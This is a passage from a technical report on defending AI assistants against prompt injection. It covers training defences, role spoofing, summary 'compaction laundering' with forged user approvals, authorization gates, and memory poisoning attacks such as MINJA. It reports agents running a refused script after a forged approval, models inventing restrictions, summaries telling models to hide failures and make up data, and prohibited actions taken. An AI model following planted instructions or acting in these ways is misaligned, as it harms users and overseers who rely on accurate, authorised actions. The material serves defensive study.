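| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SecAlign | 0% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | Over 50% | 97% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | StruQ | Near zero | 45% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | SecAlign | 0% | 8% |

The last six rows come from the SecAlign study and allow a fair comparison of the two methods. The first four come from the StruQ study, which counted any response that obeyed the planted instruction as a successful attack. The SecAlign study normally counted only responses that began with the attacker's chosen word, so a response that did the task first and then obeyed the attacker would not have counted.

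Both studies used 208 examples for each attack, so an attack that never succeeded in testing could still have a true success rate of about 1.4%. In most of the tests, the planted instruction was only to output a fixed phrase, and the models had no tools to misuse.

SecAlign left the answer quality of the two Instruct models unchanged. Training needed four large graphics processors and updated less than 0.5% of the parameters. Keeping a frozen copy of the model almost doubled the memory required.

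*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a later version of SecAlign with two changes. First, it puts the planted instruction at a random position in the data, whereas SecAlign always added it at the end. A model trained the old way might learn to give less weight to the end of a document, which is often where an invoice lists the bank details. Second, the original model writes both the correct and the wrong answers, so that training doesn't also teach it a different style. The training doesn't make the model slower to run. The SecAlign researchers, who built the model, say that a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way is more robust than existing commercial ones.

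Such training may not carry over well to attacks unlike the training examples. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B twice, once against misleading content and once against imitation markers. Each version did very well on new attacks of the kind it had trained on. Training on imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training on misleading content helped slightly against a few imitation markers, with accuracy of at most 36.2%, but gave no protection against Qwen's own marker format.

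Results from a small artificial model suggest why. After ordinary training, the model identified roles by content. Training against misleading content taught it to use structure, but it didn't learn to distinguish genuine markers from false ones, and it became vulnerable to an attack it had resisted before. When a provider claims to have trained its model against prompt injection, the buyer should ask which kinds of attack the training and the tests each covered, and whether any kinds appeared in both.

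None of these methods stops injected data, such as a false account number, because it contains no instruction to ignore.

### Separate embeddings for data

ASIDE changes the model's architecture to mark every token as instruction or data from the start. A language model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and normally uses the same one wherever the token appears. Zverev and colleagues keep the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotate those of data by 90 degrees. To rotate a vector, they split it into pairs of numbers and turn each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*).

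For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new pair has the same length and is at right angles to the old one, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The word "pay" in an invoice therefore enters the model as a clearly different vector from the same word in Maria's request. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train.

The model still has to learn what the rotation means. The researchers fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary examples, none of which contained an attack. The comparison models had the same training, and their prompts put special delimiters around the data and explained which part was which, so the comparison measures what the rotation adds to labelling in the prompt.

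ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, and answer quality changed little for most models. The table gives average attack success rates on four sets of indirect injections.

| Test set | Ordinary embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks like those in its training set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45.0% | 36.0% |

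Some failures don't show in the averages. On the last set, attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded more often with ASIDE (50.2%) than without it (45.3%). The remaining rates are also far too high for an assistant that can draft payments, although training against attacks might lower them further.

One experiment gives the kind of causal evidence that the role probes lacked. In a model trained with ASIDE, the researchers switched the planted instruction to instruction embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then carried out the instruction almost twice as often. An earlier method, which adds a learned offset to data embeddings, brought no consistent improvement. Its effect on the activations faded in later layers, while ASIDE's rotation remained easier to detect.

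Software sets the role of each token, so no wording in an email can change it. But the software must set it correctly. If a summary of a stranger's email reaches the model labeled as an instruction, the summary gets an instruction's embeddings, and the rotation does not correct the wrong label.

ASIDE is also harder to adopt than a prompt change, because a firm would need a model whose weights it can modify, further training, and serving software that passes on each token's role. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and an assistant that calls tools over many turns may behave differently.

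### Reading the figures for recent models

The training results above come from small open models. Edelman and colleagues tested role spoofing on larger commercial ones with AgentDojo, a public suite of tool-using tasks with planted injections. They first had the user ask for each malicious task directly and then planted the same request in a tool result. These are the results for office work:

| Model | Followed when planted | Followed when the user asked | Planted rate as a share of the user's |
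|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

The last column, like the separation score, compares what a model does for an outsider with what it does for the user. Claude Opus 5 followed planted requests about as often as it followed the user's own. It followed planted requests less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did, which makes it look safer, but the difference came from Opus 5 refusing more of these tasks, whoever asked.

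Refusals of that kind would do little to protect the accounts assistant, because its job is to draft payments. In a second test, Edelman and colleagues planted only ordinary tasks that a user might request, in settings that included bank accounts and email. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which the rate was 72.5%.

The tests behind these rates favored the attacker, who could put any characters into a tool result without the software escaping or rejecting them. A pipeline that blocks imitation markers might do much better. The companies behind these models have also released newer ones, which may have been trained against this attack. Still, the results show that a recent model's general resistance to injection doesn't guarantee that it can correctly identify the source of a piece of text.

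The six models in the table faced the same attack under the same conditions, so their results can be compared with one another. Edelman and colleagues changed AgentDojo's normal settings, so these results can't be compared with those a developer publishes using the normal settings. The six models also can't be ranked against the ones trained with SecAlign or ASIDE, whose tests used different planted text and no tools.

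A published success rate is therefore useful to a buyer only if they know the type of attack, the number of attempts, what counted as success, and whether the test included the provider's filters or only the model. Few published tests are likely to use documents and tools like the firm's, so the firm should test its shortlisted models on the same set of planted requests. It should also have Maria make each request herself, because otherwise a model that refuses to draft any payments would score best.

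## Passing text from one model call to the next

A firm that chooses a model good at separating instructions from data can lose the benefit if another model rewrites the text first. An intermediate model call passes its output to another model call instead of the user. It reads text by several people and writes new text, which the software labels according to how the next call will use it, regardless of who supplied the content. If neither the label nor the wording shows that part of the new text came from a stranger, the call has laundered the stranger's text.

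Query rewriting, passage compression, sub-agent reports and compaction can all pass text from one model call to the next, but a reranker that can return only ID numbers cannot.

### Calls that rewrite what they read

Suppose Maria asks what the firm owes Harlow Paper and then asks when it is due. The second question is too vague to search with, so a model rewrites it as a question about the due date of Harlow Paper's September invoice. To do this, the model uses the conversation, including the passages retrieved for her first question. If one of them was a stranger's email, its wording can change the next search, for example by adding a term that matches a second planted document. The risk grows if the software also gives the answering model the rewritten question in place of Maria's, because text partly shaped by the stranger then has the user's authority. The developer can avoid this added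 risk by using the rewritten question only for the search and sending Maria's exact words to the answering model.

Passage compression shortens retrieved passages to the parts that bear on the question. Some compressors copy sentences, so code can confirm that each sentence appears in the source and keep the source's label on it. Others write new sentences and often merge several passages. If an invoice and a stranger's email give different account numbers for Harlow Paper, the merged version may present the email's number as the current one, with no sign that the sender was unverified. It is safer to compress each passage separately and have code attach the original source to the result. The model shouldn't report the source itself, because planted text could influence what it writes.

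A sub-agent is a separate model session that does part of a task, such as reading a year of emails, and returns a report. Text passed in either direction between the main agent and the sub-agent can carry the wrong label. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts a sub-agent. The main agent writes the first prompt, and the software delivers it under the user label, although the main agent may already have read planted text. The report that comes back is the sub-agent's account of what outsiders wrote. The developer can pass it on as a tool result and limit it to fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount, each with the ID of its source document. Fei and colleagues did not measure attacks through sub-agent reports.

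A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so systems compact long conversations into summaries. Agents usually keep the full transcript in storage but stop sending it to the model, as Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context Compaction Theory*. In their example, writing a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token session for one question would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5. Agents therefore reuse the summary they have, and each later compaction builds on the one before. If the first summary attributes a stranger's claim to Maria, the model has no original to check it against. Code can still check the attribution, because the stored transcript records who sent each message.

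### Forged user lines in the summary

The software can give a conversation to the summarising model as typed messages, with a separate field recording who sent each one, or as one string with a text label in front of each message. The single string has the same weakness as unescaped delimiters, because a document can contain an imitation of the user's label. The summariser is supposed to record what the user wants, so it also records the text after the forged label.

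In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026), who works for the security company Pixee, tested this on nine open-source coding agents. The planted text was a forged line in a tool result that made the user seem to approve a command in advance. Dabirsiaghi ran each agent's own summarising prompt and message format five times with each of three leading models. Another model then judged whether the summary recorded the approval as the user's.

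| How the agent sends the conversation | Agent | Summaries with the forged approval recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| One labelled string | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 for each |
| One labelled string | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| One labelled string | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Typed messages | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 for each |

The success rate for the agents that flatten was 87% to 100%. Each typed agent had no successes in 15 runs, which is still consistent with a true rate as high as 18%. Together, the four had none in 60 runs, so a shared rate above 5% is unlikely.

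Flattening rates depend on the test. In a larger set, with 72 runs per model, pi's rate was 67% to 69%. The difference between the two groups is more informative than the rates themselves, and another comparison suggests that the label causes that difference. On models from two companies, pi recorded the planted text as the user's in 87% of runs when the text had a forged label and 6% when it did not. Repeated compacting didn't lower pi's rate, which stayed at 67% over five rounds.

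Most of these tests used only the agents' summarising components, but Dabirsiaghi also ran the complete attack in pi. The agent fetched a setup guide from an attacker's server, inspected the script the guide recommended and, while it could still see where the text came from, refused to run it. After compaction, the user asked only what came next, and the agent ran the script in three of six sessions. Without the forged line, it refused in five of six sessions and ran the script before any compaction in the other. In one of the successful attacks, the summary kept the agent's security concerns but added that the user had approved the script.

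Agents don't always act on a forged approval in the summary. In a further test, the conversation contained a detailed refusal written for the experiment. The forged approval still usually reached the summary, but the agents ran the command in only one of 40 runs with forged text. In the live tests, they never ran a command that would have stolen login details, even when the summary recorded an approval.

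### Repairing the summary

The most direct fix is to preserve each message's type. Software that has to flatten messages into one string can escape the user's label wherever it appears in a document. Dabirsiaghi expects escaping to lower the attack's success rate to that of planted text without a label, but did not test this. Escaping may help less than that, because Yang and colleagues found that models also respond to misspelled markers.

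Another fix is to check the finished summary against the user's stored messages. Requiring an exact match rejected 72% to 100% of the legitimate content in the tests, because summaries paraphrase. Dabirsiaghi's version compares each claim that the summary credits to the user with both the user's messages and the untrusted text. If the claim is closer to the untrusted text than to the user's messages by more than a set margin, the code keeps the claim but marks it as unattributed.

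At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of the forged claims and wrongly demoted 2% of the legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82% but wrongly demoted 9%. The 2% figure is based on 324 claims from only four clean sessions, and no attacker tried to get past the check. Someone who imitated Maria's way of writing could probably get past it.

A rule in the summariser's prompt was much less effective. Dabirsiaghi took the rule from Gemini CLI, which keeps its messages typed, and tested it on flattened conversations. It stopped 13% of the forgeries on Anthropic's model, 25% on OpenAI's and about 30% on Zhipu's, where the forgery success rate fell from 86% to 60%. A summariser can follow a rule against obeying planted text and still record that text as the user's wish.

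### When permissions come from the user's request

The firm could accept that the model will sometimes be misled and check its actions instead. An authorizer, a component outside the model, decides whether a proposed action is permitted. In Progent, the authorizer that Fei and colleagues studied most, a model called the policy generator reads the user's request before any tool runs. It lists the tools the agent may use, with limits on the values the agent may send to them. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against this list.

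Suppose Maria gives Harlow Paper's account number and asks the assistant to pay the September invoice. The policy would permit payment only to that account. If a stranger's email later leads the assistant to propose another account, the code blocks the payment. This works even if the email completely misleads the answering model, because the policy generator never receives the email.

The protection depends on finding the user's request. Progent identifies it by position, as the latest user message when a request arrives. Its developers' own integrations derive a policy from that message only once per session. In tests without attacks, the agent under that policy completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions. Fei and colleagues changed Progent to derive a new policy for each request, which raised the figure to 41 of 60. Their results on compaction apply to this modified version.

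Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software placed the summary in the conversation as the latest user message. The authorizer would therefore read a model's account of the whole conversation, including the stranger's email, as the user's request.

In an experiment with small models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the position of the summary made a large difference. When the software added the summary as a user message, the new policy contained the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. When it added the same summary as a tool result, the policy contained that account in none of 28 cases.

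Newer summarising models were good at flagging planted instructions. Two of them flagged the attacker's details in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them. Planted data was much harder to detect. In the test closest to Maria's situation, the user gave a landlord's account number and then asked what a notice said. The notice gave a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

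| Policy generator | Policies permitting the notice's account, from the summary | From the user's own messages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 290 of 320 (91%) | 0 of 80 |
| gpt-5.5 | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 |

The user had given the correct account number, but the summary included both that number and the one from the notice, and the software labelled the whole summary as the user's. When the notice contained an instruction instead of plain data, none of the 160 policies under either generator permitted the notice's account.

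These percentages count permissions, and an agent might not use a permission it has. When a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, continued from the summaries, it completed the transfer to the notice's account in 33 of 80 runs.

Removing account numbers from the summary doesn't solve the problem. When Fei and colleagues used a summarising prompt that left out the numbers, the policy still permitted the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking cases, because it often didn't restrict the recipient. In 26 of 80 other runs with such open policies, the agent reread the planted text, found the account there and completed the transfer.

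### A limit on what text alone can show

A better summariser or policy generator might seem to be the answer, but Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to both. Suppose a record in the conversation gives an account number, and the system has nothing but text to show who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the policy permits payment to that account when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. Then

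p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The system's decision depends only on the text, so it can't distinguish the two cases better than the text allows.

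In this invented example, emails about a supplier's new bank account come in three forms, and the system can tell them apart only by their form.

| Form of the email | Share of genuine emails | Share of forged emails |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new account plainly | 60% | 50% |
| Also quotes a recent invoice number | 30% | 20% |
| Presses for payment today | 10% | 30% |

For a table like this, the distance is half the sum of the differences between the columns, or (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20. The best rule for separating the emails accepts the first two forms and rejects the third. It accepts 90% of genuine emails and 70% of forged ones, a difference of the same 0.20. No rule that accepts 90% of genuine emails can accept fewer than 70% of forged ones. If the fraudsters copy the genuine proportions, the distance falls to zero, and any rule that accepts 90% of genuine emails also accepts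 90% of forged ones.

The bound helps explain why the summarisers flagged planted instructions but missed planted data. Few genuine documents contain an instruction addressed to an AI system, while many contain an account number. The difference is less clear in business documents. A genuine invoice also asks the reader to pay a particular account, so a forged request in the same words would be as hard to detect as forged data.

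The system can get past the limit only with information from outside the text, such as a correct role label. The label distinguishes Maria's words from an email, but it doesn't distinguish a genuine email from a forged one, because both arrive through the same mailbox.

### Carrying the user's own words across

Fei and colleagues therefore let the agent continue from the summary but give the authorizer only the user's original messages, which the software has authenticated and copied word for word. They call the component that enforces this a gate.

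The gate relies on message authentication codes. Such a code is a short tag calculated from a message with a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for a new message. In outline, the software works as follows:

```
when a user message arrives:
    count = count + 1
    tag = code over (session ID, count, message)
    store the message with its count and tag

at each compaction:
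    copy every stored user message, in order
    sign the whole list with the session ID
        and the number of this compaction

before deriving permissions:
    if every tag and the list's signature are valid,
       the compaction number is the next one expected,
       and the list runs from 1 to count without a gap:
        derive permissions from these messages alone
    else:
        permit no tool calls
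```

The tags stop an attacker from adding a forged user message. The signature on the ordered list stops an attacker from replacing a newer request with an old one, whose tag is still valid. The count stops an attacker from leaving out Maria's last message, which might cancel a payment.

Fei and colleagues ran 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions past a compaction under several arrangements.

| What the authorizer reads | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User's tasks completed |
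|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Authenticated messages | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Authenticated messages | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Authenticated messages | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Request, with no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that succeeded through the gate had also succeeded without compaction. In this test, moving the summary into a tool result did almost as well as adding the gate. The gate matters more when the latest message depends on an earlier one. In the rent test, a policy based only on the last message did not restrict the recipient in any session. The gate also supplied the earlier message containing the landlord's account, and it blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the other account.

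The researchers also tried eight ways of forging, replaying, reordering or omitting messages. In 608 trials, the gate never let an attacker's item through or accepted a list with a message missing. A simpler filter, modelled on one in Codex, which selects user messages by their metadata, gave the authorizer the same text as the gate while everything stayed inside one process. But it accepted replayed messages once the records had passed through a file that the agent could write to. If Maria's firm stores user messages in a database that the assistant can't change, the firm can read them from there and do without the tags.

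The gate protects only what the user says. If Maria asks the assistant to pay the September invoice and gives no account number, the number has to come from a document, and the bound applies again. The design lets a developer mark some tools as trusted, so the firm's supplier register could provide the account number. That trust should cover single fields rather than the whole register, which may also contain notes copied from a supplier's email. Text that Maria pastes into her message counts as hers, even if someone else wrote it.

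The gate also can't make up for an authorizer that takes permissions from other text. Progent can update its policy from tool results during a session. In the rent test, these updates added a payment to the notice's account in 8 of 80 sessions before any compaction. A developer who adopts the gate should turn off such updates or require the user to confirm them.

The secret keys must stay where the agent's tools can't read them. An attacker who can tamper with the records can still make the check fail, which stops the assistant from acting until someone intervenes. So far the tests have used replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has reported results from a product in daily use.

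### Two separate labelling decisions

Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code resisted every forged label in Dabirsiaghi's tests, but Fei and colleagues list all three among the programs that insert the summary as a user message. These results are compatible because handling forged labels and inserting the summary are different steps.

Typed messages let the summariser identify an account number as coming from an email, and the summary may record that source correctly. But the software then puts the whole summary under the user label, so an authorizer that finds the user's request by position treats the number as part of that request. Typed messages do not prevent this error, so an auditor should separately check the format of the summariser's input and the role assigned to its output.

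An agent's behavior also depends on whether it receives an earlier model's output as a user message or as a tool result. In one test, Fei and colleagues gave an agent the same summaries in both roles. The agent made the transfer the attacker wanted in 34 of 64 runs when the summary was a user message, and in 5 of 64 when it was a tool result between delimiters. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, an old model, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

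OpenAI has corrected the label in one place: Guardian, the Codex reviewer that checks risky actions against what the user authorized. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues altered stored summaries to present the attacker's payment as the user's unfinished request. The earlier version of Guardian approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases, and the later version approved it in none.

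The same mistake can occur without compaction. The software library smolagents puts tool results under the user label by default. When Fei and colleagues combined it with Progent, all 16 policies contained the attacker's account.

### Permissions and restrictions that nobody gave

A summary can misstate the user's wishes even without an attacker. In one case that Fei and colleagues cite, a Codex user reported that a summary had described the assistant's own plan as authorized by the user.

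*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measured how often this kind of error happens. Small open-weight models worked on invented office and coding tasks, and a ledger recorded which actions were allowed. Partway through, the model summarised its work, and a new session continued from the summary alone. Two AI readers then checked suspicious summaries against the ledger.

On held-out tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained a restriction that the record didn't support. False permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the two model readers saw only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. The readers were also copies of the same model, and people who checked a sample found more errors than the readers did.

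To see whether these sentences changed behaviour, Chu returned each task to the moment of compaction and reran the next session with the sentence replaced by neutral filler. In the main test, specified in advance, Chu examined false restrictions and found no reliable effect. The new session asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 with the filler (p = 0.58). In a follow-up planned after this result, Chu found a drop from 121 to 106 of 156 runs (p = 0.027). Most of that drop came from one model, and Chu considers the evidence weak.

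Many of these restrictions arose when the agent asked to act on the wrong target, the system refused, and the summary turned the refusal into a general rule. Deleting the rule still left the next session without the correct target. Adding the true permission, with the correct target, stopped most of the unnecessary requests.

False permissions are more dangerous, and removing them seemed to help. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs in two sets that Chu combined after seeing the results, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set. In the clearest cases, someone had approved an action and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary omitted or understated the withdrawal.

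Chu prevented most of the false restrictions by changing one sentence in the system prompt. He replaced "Some actions need approval" with a sentence stating that only the rules or the user's request could create such a requirement. On new test tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while requests for approvals that were required hardly changed. The new sentence suits a system whose rules list every required approval. If Maria's firm relies on an unwritten custom that large payments need a second signature, the new sentence could stop the assistant from asking for one.

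OpenAI has found more serious examples in its own training runs, according to Chu. One of its reports describes models that wrote instructions to themselves in compaction summaries. In one case, the model followed restrictions that it had invented in the previous session. Another report describes summaries with instructions to hide failures and make up missing data. OpenAI flagged these in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. It says improved grading lowered the rate in later runs. The figures come from training, so they don't show how often released models do this.

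### Constraints that disappear

Compaction can also remove a limit that someone did set. Chu cites *Governance Decay* (2026), which found that agents took prohibited actions after compaction dropped a safety constraint. Summaries can also lose details that the software asked the model to keep. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses. A list of approved accounts therefore belongs in a database, where code can look up each account.

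Suppose Maria tells the assistant not to pay Harlow Paper until the company has credited a damaged delivery. The summary might leave out this instruction but still list the September payment as the next task. The developer can lower this risk by giving the agent Maria's original messages along with the summary. The messages take up little space because they are much shorter than the documents. Rules that apply to every session belong in the system prompt, which the software adds to each model call. The payment tool's code can enforce a fixed limit, such as a maximum amount, whatever the summary contains.

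## Writing and reading stored memories

Maria's instruction not to pay Harlow Paper yet may still matter next week, after the session has closed. Many assistants save such information as notes, a process called memory consolidation. When an assistant writes a note, it selects which statements to keep and whom to attribute them to. It later reads the note back into the prompt, choosing when to do so and which label to give it.

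Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express the two steps as

*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

*M* is the store of notes, and *U* is everything the user supplies in one session, including documents. The writer *W* adds notes to the store. In a later session with new input *U*′, the reader *R* picks notes from the store, and the model *G* produces the response *y*. Someone who controls a document in *U* can therefore influence *y* without access to the store or the later session.

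### Why the delay defeats checks within one session

Suppose that on 3 September Maria asks for a summary of the mailbox, which contains a stranger's email with a false new account number for Harlow Paper. When the session closes, the note writer stores the number. A check on the assistant's actions doesn't prevent this, because nobody has asked for a payment. On 1 October Maria asks the assistant to pay the September invoice. A classifier that screens retrieved documents can't catch the email, because it isn't in the prompt. The assistant reads a note from the firm's own software and uses the number in it.

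Any protection that lasts for only one session leaves later sessions exposed to the notes it stored. If the firm disables the payment tool after a classifier flags a passage, the tool is available again in the next session unless the software attaches the flag to every note written after that point. An auditor who reads only October's log sees a genuine request and a plausible note.

The note also remains after the model that wrote it is replaced. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) reports that when two different models acted on the same stored memories, their rates of unauthorised action differed by less than one percentage point. A firm that switches to a more resistant model should therefore check the notes the old model wrote.

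Some assistants save notes through a tool that the answering model calls. Others use a separate memory manager, which may run after the conversation has ended, when it is too late to warn the user. Assistants also differ in how they read memories. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT puts all its memories in the prompt, while Mem0, a memory library for developers, retrieves those most similar to the question. An auditor needs to know which method the system uses, because if it loads every memory, a planted note reaches every session.

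### The same claim from two sources

A note can mislead the assistant even if its content is true. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark that measures "authority collapse", in which consolidation keeps a claim but drops the information about its source that limited its use. An attack that exploits this is a form of laundering.

The researchers took 50 simulated customer-service conversations about airlines, retail and telecoms from two existing datasets. From each, they wrote seven pairs of conversation histories, 350 pairs in total. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle. In the authorised history, the user states it. In the unauthorised one, it comes from someone or something else and the user never adopts it. Each of the seven pairs tests for a different mistake. For example,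 the memory writer might record a third party's report as a fact about the user, an outside procedure as a standing rule, or the assistant's suggestion as the user's decision.

A later request depends on the claim but does not repeat it, so the agent must retrieve it from memory. The agent must then make a particular tool call after the authorised history, but must not make that call after the unauthorised one. The claim is the same in both histories of a pair, so this design separates authority from truth.

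The researchers paired each of seven memory writers with each of seven language models. Each writer was a set of instructions for choosing and wording up to 16 notes. The researchers adapted five writers from the widely used memory systems Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and wrote the other two themselves. Another model, which wasn't told which writer had produced the notes, checked whether they gave the claim more authority than its source allowed.

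At least one such upgrade occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of writer and model. On average, the writers upgraded 17.8% of the unauthorised claims. The averages ranged from 7.6% to 24.0% across the seven writers and from 5.2% to 30.4% across the seven models. Because every writer used the same simplified interface, the results are not a ranking of the products whose instructions the researchers borrowed.

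### When a low rate means little was remembered

The only combination with no upgrades stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims. Omission also explains much of the overall average, since the writers left out 74.0% of these claims and kept only 8.2% with their authority unchanged. The fourth column below, calculated from the published averages, shows how often a model upgraded a claim it had stored.

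| Model | Unauthorised claims stored | Upgraded, of all | Upgraded, of those stored | Authorised claims stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 5.2% | 46% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.7% | 6.0% | 47% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.6% | 16.4% | 69% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.8% | 20.2% | 85% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 56% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 34.4% | 25.5% | 74% | 66.2% |
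| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 30.4% | 77% | 77.3% |
| Average | 26.0% | 17.8% | 68% | 61.5% |

GPT-5.5 upgraded few claims mainly because it stored few, and it also lost almost half of what the user had said. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 have nearly the same overall rate, but Flash mislabelled 85% of the claims it kept and GLM 56%. A firm comparing memory products should ask for both the overall rate and the rate among stored claims, because a product that forgets most claims looks safe on the overall rate, which would rise if its recall improved.

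The researchers demonstrated this with their simplest writer. When they marked the claim and required the writer to store it, the share of unauthorised claims kept rose from 25.3% to 83.5%, and the upgrade rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. They then also told the writer to record who had said the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, and the upgrade rate fell to 9.9%, with almost as many claims stored. Such a large fall from one instruction suggests that the writer's prompt matters a great deal, although Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the models. About one stored claim in eight still gained authority, so the instruction isn't enough for notes that can affect payments.

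### From a stored note to an action

To see what agents do with such notes, the researchers skipped the writing step and gave the agent the note directly. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| What the agent received | Took the prohibited action | Took the same action when authorised |
|---|---|---|
| The claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
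| The claim without its source, and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with the lowest authority of any source in the whole history | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim without its source, and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source, and a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

In the first row, the two rates are almost equal, so the agents did not distinguish authorised claims from unauthorised ones. The general warning halved both rates, making the agents less likely to act in either case. Only the correct labels made the agents treat the two cases differently. Even with those labels, GPT-5.4 mini took the prohibited action 33.1% of the time when the note's wording left out the source, so a label is a weak control if the model can ignore it.

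The 50.3% figure applies once a claim is in the prompt without its source. In a full run, the writer may omit the claim or the reader may fail to return it. Zhan and colleagues tested the whole sequence with Gemini 3.1 Pro as both writer and agent. Qwen3.7-Max found the message that best supported each note, and code labelled the note according to that message's role. Notes supported by user messages were authorised, while those supported by tool results needed the user's approval before the agent could act on them.

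The agent took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with automatic labels. It completed about 40% of the 350 authorised tasks either way (139 without labels and 140 with them). The labels couldn't raise that figure because the writer had stored only 256 of the 350 authorised claims.

The result is encouraging, but the 350 pairs include some that the researchers had used to choose the models. In 70 pairs set aside for testing, the count fell from 10 to 0. That is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 4%, or more if variations on the same conversation tend to fail together. The labelling model also gave too much authority to 0.6% of the notes, although none of these errors led to a prohibited action. The tests did not include text written to make the labelling model choose the wrong message, which an attacker would try next.

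### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

An attacker may be able to plant a memory just by using the assistant. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack on agents that store past questions with the reasoning behind each answer and reuse them as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared by all users. The attacker asks a series of questions that lead the agent to store reasoning that replaces one item with another, such as one patient's records with a second patient's. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent makes the same substitution.

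Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, shopping and general questions, all built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the attacker's reasoning for 98.2% of the planted questions and repeated it for 76.8% of the victims' questions. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for one shopping agent.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a health-record agent, using 50 wordings, to test whether it would succeed as often when the store already held correct memories. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. With six genuine memories in the store, two of them about the same patient, the success rates fell to 6.7% and zero. They rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten memories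 for each question instead of three.

Those low figures come from one pair of patients and one question. The attacker sent only two to four planted questions, compared with 10 or 15 in the original study. The agent also retrieved memories by counting differing characters, which favours past questions with the same patient number, whereas Dong and colleagues mostly used embeddings. The store in the original tests did contain 30 or 50 harmless questions, though none about the victim. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, success on patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but on medication and shopping it stayed above 80%.

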